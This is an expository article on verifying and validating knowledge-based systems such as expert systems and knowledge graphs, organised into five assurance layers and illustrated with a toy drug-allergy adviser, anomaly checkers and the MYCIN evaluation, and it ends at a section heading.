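# Assurance of knowledge-based and learned systems, layer by layer

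## Knowledge-based systems and the five layers of their assurance

A knowledge-based system is a computer program that keeps its knowledge as explicit statements, separate from the procedure that reasons with them. The stored facts and rules make up its knowledge base. The inference engine derives conclusions from the knowledge base and the facts of a case. Most early programs of this type were expert systems, which perform specialised tasks that normally require human expertise. The best known is MYCIN, a medical diagnosis program. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, mention others, including R1/XCON, which configured computers for the manufacturer Digital, and ExperTAX, which advised on corporate tax planning.

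Conventional programs also contain knowledge, but in a different form from knowledge-based systems. Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a report written for NASA with "intelligent" cockpit aids in mind, illustrates the difference with temperature conversion. A knowledge-based system could store the single declaration C = (F − 32) × 5/9 and use it to convert in both directions, provided its reasoning component can solve an equation for whichever quantity is missing. A conventional program would have a procedure with two branches, one computing C from F and the other F from C. The programmer uses the relation between the scales to write both branches, but the program contains only the resulting procedure.

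Because knowledge is kept separate from procedure, a pharmacist can add a drug to the knowledge base without changing the engine. A developer can also use a ready-made engine, in a package called a shell, and supply only the knowledge. Some engines work forward from the known facts, applying rules until they yield no new facts, while others work backward from a question, looking for rules and facts that would answer it.

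A learned model, here usually a neural network, has no such division. Its behaviour depends on numbers (weights) fitted to data. After training on a large set of past prescriptions, it might answer the same questions as a knowledge-based system about which drugs suit which patients. But its information about penicillins would be implicit knowledge, spread through the weights, so a pharmacist would have no written statement about amoxicillin to check.

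### The prescribing adviser

Consider a small program that checks prescriptions against allergies. Its knowledge base needs only a few lines:

- class(amoxicillin, penicillin)
- class(doxycycline, tetracycline)
- allergic(Ann, penicillin)
- unsafe(d, p) if class(d, c) and allergic(p, c)

The first two lines assign drugs to classes, and the third is an entry from a patient's record. The last line is the rule that a drug is unsafe for a patient who is allergic to its class, where d stands for any drug, p for any patient and c for any class. Nothing in the knowledge base describes when a drug is safe, so the adviser reports by default that d is safe for p if the engine cannot derive unsafe(d, p).

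Suppose Ann's doctor is considering amoxicillin and enters the drug's name in her record. The program turns the entry into the query unsafe(amoxicillin, Ann). Working backward, the engine looks for rules whose conclusion has this form and finds only one. It substitutes amoxicillin for d and Ann for p, and must then find a class c for which class(amoxicillin, c) and allergic(Ann, c) both hold. The fact class(amoxicillin, penicillin) gives c = penicillin. The engine then looks for allergic(Ann, penicillin) and finds it in the record. Both conditions are met, so the conclusion follows and the screen shows "unsafe".

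The doctor tries doxycycline instead. The engine gets c = tetracycline and looks for allergic(Ann, tetracycline). It finds no such entry and has no other rule to try, so the derivation fails and the adviser reports doxycycline as safe. Ann is in fact allergic to penicillins and not to tetracyclines, so both answers are correct about her allergies.

### Assurance, specification, verification and validation

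Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence and argument, that a system has a stated property. MITRE's *The AI Assurance Landscape* (2025), a synthesis of existing frameworks and reports, gives the generally accepted goals for AI systems: deployed systems should be free of vulnerabilities, function as intended, produce valid, verifiable and robust outcomes, and act in a principled and ethical manner. Goals this broad must be narrowed before anyone can collect evidence for them. For the adviser, one narrow property is enough to work with: it never reports a drug as safe for a patient who is allergic to the drug's class.

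A specification is a precise statement of what a system or component must do. For example, a specification might require the adviser, for every drug d and patient p, to answer "unsafe" if the knowledge base contains class(d, c) and allergic(p, c) for some class c, and "safe" otherwise. This is close to the property above, but it concerns entries in a knowledge base rather than patients and their allergies.

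Verification means showing that a system meets its specification; formal verification does so by mathematical proof. Validation means showing that the specification, or the finished system, is what the situation calls for. Preece's *Building the Right System Right* repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's slogan that verification is building the system right and validation is building the right system. A proof that the adviser gives the specified answer for every d and p would be verification. Whether a doctor needs a program that answers this way is a question of validation, and studying the code cannot settle it. Preece treats verification as part of validation, since a badly built system is unlikely to be the right one, but he doubts that verification alone can validate a system, because users' real requirements are so hard to capture in writing.

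In Rushby's account, verification checks that each level of specification, and finally the code, fully and exclusively implements the level above it. Validation compares the delivered program directly with what its users originally asked for. In 1988, verification usually meant people reading descriptions of the software, while validation depended on running it, and each found errors that the other missed.

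Rushby remarks of requirements and specifications for AI software that "generally there aren't any", so a failure in the field could go unnoticed because users did not know what the correct output should have been. An error in a diagnosis might be discovered only at an autopsy, or when a mechanic took the engine apart. Kroll and Berzins write that the specification of an expert system is often implicit, because developers supply facts and rules, the inference engine recombines them, and the behaviour is whatever results. In other AI systems the specification is inductively defined, which for a learned model means that examples take the place of a statement of what the model should do.

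Rushby proposed dividing the requirements so that one part could be vague without making the rest vague. Service requirements cover things like input and output formats, processing rate and explanation facilities, and he saw no reason for them to be less rigorous than those for conventional software. Competency requirements concern knowledge or rely on a comparison with human skill. They may have to stay vague, as in his example of a program that must diagnose faults in a machine as competently as the factory's experts.

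He further divides competency requirements into desired ones, which describe how well the system should perform, and minimum ones, which define how badly it may perform. His example is AALPS, a program developed at SRI, his own institute, to plan the loading of army equipment onto transport aircraft. The desired competency is a near-optimal loading plan, which is hard to define and harder to check. The minimum competency is precise. The aircraft's trim must stay within certain limits at every stage while the crew moves heavy equipment around inside and drops it by parachute. A separate program can test this by computing the centre of gravity from the plan.

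Desired competency usually has to be measured against people. In one evaluation of MYCIN that Rushby describes, a panel of experts judged the program's recommendations mixed in with those of nine humans, who ranged from students to faculty members. The panel rated the program correct in 65% of cases, and none of the nine humans scored above 62.5%. Such a result is good evidence that a system works about as well as its human counterparts, but it does not limit how much harm the system could do in the remaining 35% of cases. Rushby made the same point in a workshop paper, *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems* (1988), arguing that for many systems the important question about deployment is how badly they can fail.

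The adviser's service requirements are that it accept drug names in the format of the clinic's records and answer within a second. Agreeing with a good clinical pharmacist would be a desired competency requirement. The property stated earlier, that it never reports a drug as safe for a patient allergic to its class, is a minimum competency requirement, and a guarantee looks most attainable for this one.

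### The five layers

The property depends on every step between Ann's allergy and the word on the doctor's screen. These steps fall into five layers.

Accuracy is whether the stored knowledge is true of the world and, where the reasoning needs it, complete. For the adviser, the questions are whether amoxicillin is a penicillin and whether the records list every allergy the patients have.

The representation layer concerns whether the system's language can express the distinctions that the desired property depends on. The adviser's language has terms for drugs, classes and patients, and a yes-or-no allergy relation. Assuring this layer means checking whether these are enough to state what makes a drug unsafe for someone with an allergy.

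The inference layer concerns whether the conclusions the reasoning method permits follow from the knowledge. For the adviser, this means checking whether "unsafe" follows from the rule and the facts, and whether "safe" follows from the engine's failure to derive "unsafe".

Mapping concerns whether the system turns inputs into the right symbols, and conclusions into the right actions or claims about the world. For a medical adviser, this includes checking whether the record the program opened belongs to the patient in the room, and whether the doctor takes "safe" on the screen to mean what the program has established.

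The implementation layer concerns whether the running program carries out the reasoning method as defined. The method requires the engine to check every class of the drug against every allergy in the patient's record, so the implementation is correct only if the code does this.

"Mapping" here means only the link between symbols and the world, although software engineers also use the word for the translation of a design into code. Whether the code translates the design faithfully is a question of implementation. The technique that Preece calls cross-reference verification includes checking that every concept in a description of the knowledge appears as a data structure in the finished program. It therefore provides evidence about implementation, not mapping, since a program can pass it completely while the wrong patient's record is open.

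The layers are worth separating because they need different evidence, often from different people. A pharmacist can settle whether amoxicillin is a penicillin, and a programmer can check that a loop visits every record, without either knowing the other's field. Showing that the adviser is safe to use takes more than either check, because it requires an argument that joins all five layers.

### Where the division comes from

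The five-way split organizes distinctions that researchers on expert systems drew for several different purposes, mostly between 1980 and the late 1990s. There is less later work, and *Validation of knowledge-based systems* (2015), a reassessment of the field, reports that research had declined drastically over the preceding decade.

The oldest and deepest of these distinctions comes from Allen Newell's address as first president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Engineers already described computers at several levels, from electronic devices through circuits and logic up to the program, or symbol, level. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) proposed another level above these. At the knowledge level, an observer describes a system only by its goals, its possible actions and what it knows, and predicts its behaviour from the single principle that a system will select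 an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. Knowledge is then whatever an observer can ascribe to the system that makes this prediction work. How the system encodes that knowledge is described at the symbol level, in terms of data structures and the processes that operate on them.

Newell summarises the relation between knowledge and representation as "Representation = Knowledge + Access". The mutilated chessboard, an old puzzle he discusses, illustrates this. Two diagonally opposite corner squares are removed from a chessboard, and the task is to show that dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, cannot cover the remaining 62. A program that represents the task as all the ways of laying down dominoes faces a hopeless search. If it instead represents the task by the numbers of black and white squares left, the answer is immediate. Each domino covers one square of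 each colour, but the removed corners have the same colour, so 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other remain.

Newell gives a more exact definition for knowledge stored as logical expressions L₁, …, Lₙ. He defines the system's knowledge as everything that can be inferred from all of them together (L₁ ∧ … ∧ Lₙ). By this definition, the adviser has the knowledge that amoxicillin is unsafe for Ann before any doctor asks, because the rule and two facts imply it. The symbol level contains only the rule, the facts and a procedure that may or may not derive the conclusion from them. Newell concedes that no person knows all the implications of an arbitrary set of axioms, and he calls the knowledge level an approximation, often a poor one.

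Newell's account already contains much of the five-way split. Accuracy belongs to the knowledge level, although his definition does not address it, because an observer could predict the behaviour of a badly misinformed adviser by ascribing false beliefs to it. Representation and inference both belong to the symbol level. Newell keeps them together because he holds that a data structure represents nothing without the processes that use it. He comes close to mapping when he equates a system's actions with symbol systems that have transducers, the parts that convert between symbols and physical signals. On implementation, he observes that errors at a lower level propagate upward and produce behaviour that nobody can explain at the higher level.

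Vermesan and Bench-Capon (1995), in *Techniques for the verification and validation of knowledge-based systems*, applied the distinction between the knowledge level and the symbol level to assurance. They used it to organise a survey of European work on checking such systems, so that they could analyse methods "beyond the implementation level". This gives three places to look for a fault: in what the system knows, in how it encodes and uses the knowledge, and in the program. Preece makes a similar division among the documents that a project produces. A conceptual model describes the knowledge in terms of real-world entities and relations, a design model specifies data structures and a search method, and the implemented system follows from the design. The advantage of his division is that an inspector can examine each item. A domain expert can proofread a conceptual model, for instance, but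 will probably struggle with the formal languages used at the later stages.

Rushby's NASA report names four characteristics that make knowledge-based systems unreliable: the way people develop them, their dependence on an explicit body of knowledge, their nondeterminism, and the unsoundness of their inference engines. The dependence on explicit knowledge belongs to the accuracy layer. Under the same heading, Rushby reports that the notation chosen in advance tends to steer which knowledge the developers collect, which is a problem of representation. Unsoundness belongs to the inference layer, because an unsound engine can derive conclusions that don't follow from its premises. Nondeterminism arises when the engine has to choose among several open lines of search. It belongs to inference if the method itself leaves the choice open, and to implementation if the program departs from the method.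 Rushby also addresses implementation in his service requirements, where he asks for precise specifications of what a shell provides and assurance that it does so reliably.

O'Keefe and O'Leary arrange the quality of an expert system as a ladder of five rungs. Verification is at the bottom, and validation rests on it. Above them are credibility, the extent to which users can believe the system; assessment, its fit with the user in such things as speed, interface and security; and evaluation, its benefit to the organisation that pays for it. Problems on a lower rung tend to cause problems higher up. The rungs are judgements about a whole system and do not correspond one to one with the five layers. Most of what the layers cover falls under verification and validation. The upper rungs can still mislead, because users may believe a poorly validated system that gives wrong advice quickly through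 a beautiful interface.

O'Keefe and O'Leary's survey does contribute to the split by noting that an expert system is both a piece of software and a model of human knowledge. Even fully verified software may embody a wrong model, which is why implementation and accuracy are separate layers. They also advise developers who build their own engine to verify it separately from the knowledge base, and normally before it. Their survey includes a list from Landry and colleagues, who worked on models in general, and this list is closer to the layers than the ladder is. It distinguishes the quality of the data, the capacity of the formal model to describe the problem correctly, the quality of the solution mechanism, the applicability of the resulting recommendations, and the relevance of the underlying theories. These roughly cover accuracy, representation, inference and the output side of mapping.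 The list omits program bugs, presumably because O'Keefe and O'Leary deal with them under verification.

The older distinctions mark the mapping layer least clearly, perhaps because a person usually stood at both ends of an expert system, typing in the findings and deciding what to do with the advice. This was a weaker safeguard than it looked. Rushby records folklore that users either ignore such advice or rely on it completely, in which case the system is in effect autonomous and the human is its actuator. When a program builds its own model of its surroundings, there is no longer a person supplying the input either. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) starts from that situation. An autonomous vehicle needs an accurate model of its world to act well, but a perception system based on machine learning builds that model, and Bloomfield and Rushby write that,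 from the standpoint of dependability, nobody can assure its accuracy.

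## The accuracy of the stored knowledge

Suppose the line class(amoxicillin, penicillin) is missing from the adviser's knowledge base. Ann's doctor enters amoxicillin, and the engine looks for a class that contains the drug. It finds none, so it cannot derive unsafe(amoxicillin, Ann), and the adviser reports the drug as safe. Ann gets a penicillin even though the doctor opened the right record, the rule is correct, the engine searched everything it should, and the code has no bug.

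Nobody could establish this fault by studying the program alone. If amoxicillin belonged to a family of drugs that Ann tolerates, the same program would give her doctor the correct answer. A check of the program alone must give the same result in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them. Evidence about accuracy has to come from outside the program, such as from a pharmacology reference, an expert, or what happens to patients.

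Even a little outside information can help the checker find omissions. If it also had the clinic's stock list, it could report that amoxicillin is on the list but has no recorded class. But it would still miss an incorrect entry such as class(amoxicillin, tetracycline).

### Checking a rule base for anomalies

In the early 1980s researchers began writing programs that search a knowledge base for suspicious patterns, or anomalies. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe's *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* describes one written for ONCOCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on patients in experimental cancer treatment. The checking program looks for four patterns. Two rules that apply in the same situation contradict each other if they give incompatible results, and are redundant if they give the same result. A rule is subsumed if another rule gives the same result under fewer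 conditions, and so applies wherever the first one does. A case is uncovered if it calls for a conclusion that no rule supplies.

*Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes CHECK, a program that Lockheed's developers wrote for their own expert-system framework. CHECK also looks for circular rules and unreachable conclusions. Rules are circular if a conclusion depends on itself, as when a drug needs monitoring if it is risky and is risky if it needs monitoring. A conclusion is unreachable if it depends on a condition that matches neither a possible input nor the result of another rule.

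Four invented rules for drug dosage show how such a checker works. The age groups are child, adult and elderly, and they do not overlap.

1. Give the full dose if the patient is an adult.
2. Give half the dose if the patient's kidneys are impaired.
3. Give half the dose if the patient is a child with normal kidneys.
4. Give half the dose if the patient is elderly and has impaired kidneys.

The ONCOCIN checker collects the rules that set the same quantity in the same context and makes a table with a row for every combination of conditions, six rows in this case.

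| Age group | Kidneys | Rules that apply | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Normal | 3 | Half |
| Child | Impaired | 2 | Half |
| Adult | Normal | 1 | Full |
| Adult | Impaired | 1 and 2 | Full and half |
| Elderly | Normal | None | None |
| Elderly | Impaired | 2 and 4 | Half |

The fourth row contains a contradiction. Some adults have impaired kidneys, and their correct dose cannot be both full and half, so at least one of rules 1 and 2 is false as written, though the table does not show which. A doctor would probably correct rule 1 by restricting it to patients with normal kidneys. The fifth row is a gap. The ONCOCIN checker would print the conditions of the missing rule and leave its conclusion blank for an expert to fill in. Rule 2 subsumes rule 4, so rule 4 could be removed.

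The checker found the contradiction only because it was set up to treat the two doses as mutually exclusive. Somebody has to declare less obvious incompatibilities, such as being male and being pregnant. Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, leave the user to decide whether a contradiction comes from the rules, from an input that could never occur, or from the declaration. So a contradiction proves that something is false, but what is false may be an assumption made for the check.

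Consistency proves much less. It shows that the rules could all be true together, but gives no evidence that they are. Suppose the doctor makes the correction to rule 1, deletes rule 4 and adds a rule giving elderly patients with normal kidneys the full dose, so that every row has exactly one dose. If someone then swaps the words "full" and "half" throughout, every row still has exactly one dose and the checker reports no errors, but patients with impaired kidneys get the full dose and healthy adults get half.

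The other anomalies are weaker evidence of error than a contradiction, which is the only one that Suwa and colleagues regard as a guaranteed mistake. A checker that requires a rule for every combination of conditions will report a missing rule for pregnant men, although none is needed. Redundancy may do no harm until somebody edits one copy of a rule and forgets the other, but in a system that adds up scores, two copies count the same evidence twice. A subsumed rule is often a sign that another rule lacks a condition. The University of Texas at Austin's *Rule Subsumption* gives the example of an engineering rule that predicts metal fatigue only if the load will recur more than 10,000 times. A version without that condition would apply far too widely and would subsume the correct rule. But in a Bell Canada system that Preece and Shinghal examined, the developer had written subsumed rules on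 purpose, placing the more specific rule first because the engine used the first one that matched.

Preece and Shinghal ran their own checker, COVER, on five systems that the developers had finished testing and delivered, and it still found real errors. A fault-diagnosis program for NASA had a rule that could never apply because it required one control to be off while the gyro was on, which was impossible. The rule should have required the control to be on. In DISPLAN, a care-planning program for the UK health service, one rule concluded that a homeless patient would not be going home and another that going home was irrelevant. Preece counts 40 conflicts in DISPLAN, which had 405 rules and other objects. The most thorough checks trace every chain of rules, and the number of chains grows exponentially with their length, but the chains in these five systems were short enough to trace them all.

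### MYCIN and its judges

A rule base can be consistent and still be wrong throughout, so developers also compare a system's advice with an external standard. *Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* (Tsai, Vishnuvajjala and Zhang, 1997) summarises industry surveys on the accuracy of these systems. According to the surveys, a domain expert had checked the knowledge base in 59% of projects, yet 75% of the systems were less accurate than expected and 65% were less accurate than the experts.

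The evaluation of MYCIN mentioned earlier was a much more careful comparison than most. Yu, Fagan and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, report that a physician unfamiliar with the program's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's files, and had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial cases. MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student each prescribed drugs from the same written summaries, and the humans could use any books and take as long as they liked. The treatment the hospital's own doctors had given counted as a tenth prescription for each case.

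Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, acted as judges. For each of the ten cases, every judge wrote their own recommendation and then rated ten prescriptions, one from each prescriber, as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. This gave 800 ratings in total. The prescriptions came in random order and a standard format, and the judges did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer.

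| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority (of 10) | Cases missing a treatable pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| Hospital's actual treatment | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
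| Student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN led the best faculty member by only two ratings across ten cases, so the table does not show that it prescribed better than the specialists. Its result in the last column is more impressive. MYCIN and the hospital's doctors both covered every treatable pathogen, but the doctors tended to do it by prescribing several broad-spectrum drugs, while MYCIN was more selective.

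These scores are indirect evidence about the knowledge base, because the judges rated prescriptions. A good prescription requires true rules, sound reasoning and a working program, so a bad one could result from a failure in any of the three.

The judges also often disagreed. In one of the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it prescribed penicillin alone for meningococcal meningitis. Four of the judges had made the same choice, and the other four wanted to add a second drug. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter by members of the MYCIN project, reports that any two judges agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59.1% of the time. The judges accepted 428 of the 800 prescriptions, or 53.5%, and two people who accepted prescriptions at random at that rate would agree about half the time. Judges were inconsistent in 37 ratings, for example by rating identical treatments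 differently, while only two ratings separated first place from second. The project found that neither differences in strictness nor rival schools of thought explained much of the disagreement.

In two evaluations before this study, judges who knew they were assessing a computer gave MYCIN approval ratings of about 75%. Its developers found this disappointing and thought 90% was a reasonable threshold for clinical use. After seeing the faculty's scores, they concluded that 90% may have been unrealistic for anyone.

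The chapter explains why the project compared MYCIN's advice with experts' judgement rather than with the facts of each case. If MYCIN recommends drugs that cover the four most likely bacteria, and the laboratory later finds a fifth that no expert expected, it is hard to call the recommendation wrong. Patients also die under the best available treatment and recover under poor treatment. The project therefore counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be mistaken. This standard cannot reveal errors that the experts share, which is a serious limitation for a knowledge base built from experts' judgement, because those are the errors it is most likely to contain.

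### Which techniques find which faults

Researchers can test how well a checking technique works by putting known faults into a knowledge base and counting how many the technique finds. Preece reviews five studies of checking techniques in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, and three of them used this method.

Researchers at the University of Minnesota put faults into a 41-rule system for chip manufacturing at three stages of its development. They compared a simple anomaly checker with function-based testing, which takes its test cases from what the system is supposed to do, and structure-based testing, which chooses cases that exercise each part of the program.

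| Technique | Specification faults found | Design faults found | Implementation faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly checking | 38% | 27% | 19% |
| Structure-based testing | 54% | 68% | 74% |
| Function-based testing | 75% | 92% | 62% |

Testing did much better, but Preece points out that the system was small enough to test on every possible input, which is rarely possible in industry, and that the checker could compare only two rules at a time.

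In a study by the contractor SAIC of two systems from the nuclear power industry, people with an anomaly checker found almost twice as many faults as people who only read the rules, in 18% less time and with half as many false alarms. With a tool called VERITE, they found 59% of the faults. The best evidence in the review for using several techniques together comes from the University of Savoie, where researchers made three faulty versions of a real 207-rule program for diagnosing aerospace faults and ran three tools on each. In every version, a checker for conflicts and redundancy found at least 35% of the faults, while a checker for gaps and a generator of test cases each found at least 27%. Together, the tools found at least 61% of the faults in every version, and fewer than 29% of the detected faults were found by more than one tool.

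The remaining two studies are harder to interpret. Rushby and Crow, at SRI, looked for faults that were already present in a 100-rule aerospace system, so nobody knew how many they had missed. The COVER study described above did not compare the tool with any other technique. Preece concludes that the data are sparse, and almost impossible to combine because the systems, tools and types of fault all differed. He found no data on the effectiveness of formal proof. Experiments with planted faults also provide little evidence about false rules that everyone in the field believes, because researchers must already know a rule is wrong to count it as a fault.

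### Can a system check its own knowledge?

All these methods need people, and the work grows with the knowledge base. Tsai and colleagues note that XCON, Digital's configuration program, grew from 200 rules in 1979 to 17,000 in 1989. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from the results of their own actions, thinks the system should do the work instead. In *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), he argues that how much knowledge an AI system can build up and keep correct is limited by how much of it the system can check without human help. If it cannot tell whether it is working properly, a person has to find and fix the mistakes.

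Sutton does not think verifying knowledge is easy. Stating that there is a book on the table takes a few words, but verifying it involves everything one would see and feel on picking the book up. On this view, knowledge has to be connected to predictions about experience, which the system can compare with what happens.

The adviser could do some of this. "Doxycycline is safe for Ann" is a prediction that she will take the drug without an allergic reaction, and her record may later show whether she did. Checking such predictions can give real assurance if there are enough patients. If n independent patients take a drug and none reacts, the 95% upper confidence limit p on the reaction rate satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is roughly 3/n. Showing that fewer than one patient in 1,000 reacts would therefore take about 3,000 patients with no reactions.

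But the adviser's missing line about amoxicillin would come to light only after someone like Ann had reacted to the drug. A false warning might never come to light. If the knowledge base wrongly listed doxycycline as a penicillin, doctors would stop giving it to patients with Ann's allergy, so no uneventful treatments would contradict the entry. The relation between treatment and outcome, which troubled the MYCIN project, is a problem here too, because a patient who recovers despite the wrong drug appears to confirm the rule that led to it. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the stored fact, in the reasoning, or in the record of what happened.

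Some knowledge also takes much longer to test than to state. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a novel diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but would take years to evaluate in a general population. A system that accepted only what it had verified would have to do without such knowledge in the meantime, or take it on someone else's authority.

Sutton's argument is persuasive about what a system needs to maintain a large body of knowledge without help, but less so as a limit on all AI systems, since a pharmacist can keep the adviser's drug list accurate even though the adviser verifies nothing. A system that checks its knowledge by prediction still needs outside evidence that its observations are reliable and that it is testing the right predictions. It must also be able to correct the errors it finds without damaging the rest of its knowledge.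 In June 2026, The Decoder reported Sutton's more recent view that reliable continual learning remains the big open prerequisite for systems that build each stage of learning on the last.

### Error rates in large knowledge bases

Many current knowledge bases are knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as class(amoxicillin, penicillin). A large graph contains too many triples for people to check, so researchers estimate its accuracy from a sample. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) sets out the method. An expert marks each sampled triple 1 if correct and 0 if not. With a suitable sampling scheme, the average of these marks is an unbiased estimate of the whole graph's accuracy, with a confidence interval around it.

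The estimate depends on what "correct" means. In *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026), two PhD students checked 200 entities and 200 relations from an automatically built graph and found that 97% of the entities and 95.5% of the relations were consistent with the source texts. For the relations, a sample of this size gives a 95% interval of about 92% to 98%. The students compared the graph only with its sources, so a mistake copied faithfully from a drug handbook would pass, although the paper treats the result as ensuring factual accuracy.

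Reference answers also contain errors. *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (2026) examined facts that language models had extracted from documents and a benchmark had marked as wrong. Using two other models as judges, it estimated that the documents supported 15.8% of these "wrong" facts for one extractor and 20.5% for another, and that the benchmark's compilers had left them out.

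The estimate also depends on who judges the facts. In *From SQL Errors to Concept Gaps* (2026), experts rated 63.8% of the triples in a small graph for teaching databases as fully correct and 7.4% as invalid. A language model given the same instructions rated 67.4% as fully correct, and it was clearly more generous than the experts on another part of the evaluation. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) estimates the share of false facts at 1.7% with one set of model judgements and 4.2% with another model's labels. The same study tested an automatic check on facts already known to be true or false. The check flagged every error it could judge, but it also flagged 99.4% of the true facts, so a flag gave almost no information about whether a fact was false.

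Because of these differences, no single error rate applies to all knowledge graphs. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) repeats an estimate that about 26% of the triples in NELL, a large, automatically built graph, are false, or some 600,000 triples. The survey identifies the shortage of reliable labels for errors as the main obstacle to detecting them automatically.

Facts also go out of date. *DRBENCHER* (2026) describes a set of test questions generated from knowledge graphs and checked by seven expert annotators. Stale or incorrect graph data caused 30 (35%) of the errors they found, mostly in company filings, whose figures change every quarter. An accuracy estimate therefore applies only to the date of the sample.

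Sampling stored triples cannot reveal what is missing, because an absent triple cannot be drawn. Measuring completeness requires a separate list of facts to compare against. *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* used 17,284 facts that human annotators had identified in the documents, and found that five extraction set-ups together recovered only 35.47% of them.

The adviser's minimum requirement allows no exceptions, so even an excellent accuracy rate falls short of it. If 99.9% of 2,000 drug entries are correct, two are wrong, and either could be the one that matters to Ann. A pharmacist can check every entry in a list of this size and repeat the check whenever the stock changes. Starting from the drugs on the clinic's shelves lets the pharmacist find missing entries too.

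## Representation and the mapping between symbols and world

Suppose the pharmacist has finished checking and every line of the adviser's knowledge base is true. It contains allergic(Ann, penicillin) and allergic(Ben, penicillin). Ann's reaction to penicillin was a mild rash, but Ben, another patient, almost died after one tablet. Now both have a dangerous infection that penicillin treats better than any other drug. A doctor might accept the risk of another rash for Ann but would not give the drug to Ben, whereas the adviser reports "unsafe" for both.

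This is a failure of representation, and no new rule can fix it while the language stays the same. The two entries are identical except for the names, so any general rule gives both patients the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. The adviser still never reports a drug as safe for a patient allergic to its class, because that property does not depend on severity. But the doctor might want a program that warns against penicillin only when the likely reaction is worse than the infection, and nobody can write that requirement in the adviser's language.

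Cross-reactions cause similar trouble. Some patients who are allergic to penicillins also react to cephalosporins, a related family of antibiotics, but many do not. The language cannot express "some", so the developer must either list cephalosporins as penicillins, which makes the adviser reject them for every patient with Ann's allergy, or leave the connection out, which makes it accept them for every such patient.

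One way to find these gaps is to ask clinicians for pairs of patients who need different advice, then compare how the knowledge base describes them. A single pair with identical descriptions proves that the language is too poor. Finding no such pair is weaker evidence that the language is adequate, since the clinicians may have missed an important distinction.

A richer representation language helps only if people record the extra detail it allows. *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling* reports that electronic health records typically have fields for the reaction and its severity, but most make them optional, and 30–50% of allergy labels lack the information needed to grade a patient's risk. A blank severity field is a gap in the stored knowledge, so it belongs to the accuracy layer. A nurse can fill it by asking the patient, but if the record has no such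 field, someone has to redesign the record.

### Expressiveness and tractability

Severity is easy to add to the adviser. The allergy relation gets a third place, as in allergic(Ben, penicillin, severe), and the engine works as before. Other additions are harder. Suppose a third patient, Tom, took amoxicillin and ibuprofen on the same day and came out in hives. His doctor knows that he is allergic to one of them but not which. The adviser's language can't express this because it allows only definite facts and rules with a single conclusion. In lecture slides, Brachman and Levesque (2005) explain that languages that allow efficient reasoning generally exclude such knowledge, because a reasoner would have to consider every alternative. Ten independent facts like Tom's leave 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

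The cost can rise very suddenly. Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, compare two small languages for describing types of things. The smaller one, FL⁻, builds descriptions with three operators:

- AND joins descriptions, so (AND male doctor) describes a male doctor.
- ALL restricts everything in a relation, so (ALL child doctor) describes someone whose children are all doctors.
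- SOME requires at least one thing in a relation, so (SOME child) describes a parent.

The larger language, FL, adds one operator, RESTR, which narrows a relation. For example, (RESTR child male) means "son".

One description subsumes another if everything that fits the second must also fit the first. In FL⁻ this is easy to decide. The procedure removes nested ANDs, collects all the restrictions on each relation, and checks that every part of the more general description has a matching part in the more specific one. For descriptions of length n, it takes on the order of n² steps.

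In FL, matching part by part no longer works. Someone's friends might satisfy two conditions: every friend who has a child is rich, and every friend whose children are all doctors is rich. All the friends are then rich. A friend who has a child is rich by the first condition. A friend with no children is rich by the second, because they have no child who isn't a doctor. Neither condition alone implies that all the friends are rich, so the reasoner must consider the two cases separately, and each further condition of this kind can double the number of cases.

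Brachman and Levesque prove that subsumption in FL is co-NP-complete, which makes it as hard as deciding whether one sentence of propositional logic implies another. Computer scientists strongly believe that no method can solve all such problems in polynomial time. For a description of length n = 50, a method that takes n² steps needs 2,500, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10¹⁵. These are worst cases, and many real descriptions are much easier. It is hard to guess which additions to FL⁻ will make subsumption intractable. Brachman and Levesque also added two other operators to FL⁻, which together can describe a person with at least two grandchildren, and subsumption remained tractable.

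So a developer who makes the language more expressive to fix a representation failure may get an engine that cannot always finish. The adviser reports a drug as safe when it fails to derive "unsafe". If it treated running out of time as a failed derivation, it would report a drug as safe whenever the question took too long to answer.

Developers can also make the opposite mistake of simplifying a description until a tool can handle it. In *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Vassev, a software engineer, describes how engineers merge many system states into a few coarse ones so a verification tool can explore them all. He warns that the simplified model may no longer represent the system adequately. A model that merges a rash and a fatal reaction into "allergic" has this defect, and a proof about the model would not reveal it.

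### The qualification problem

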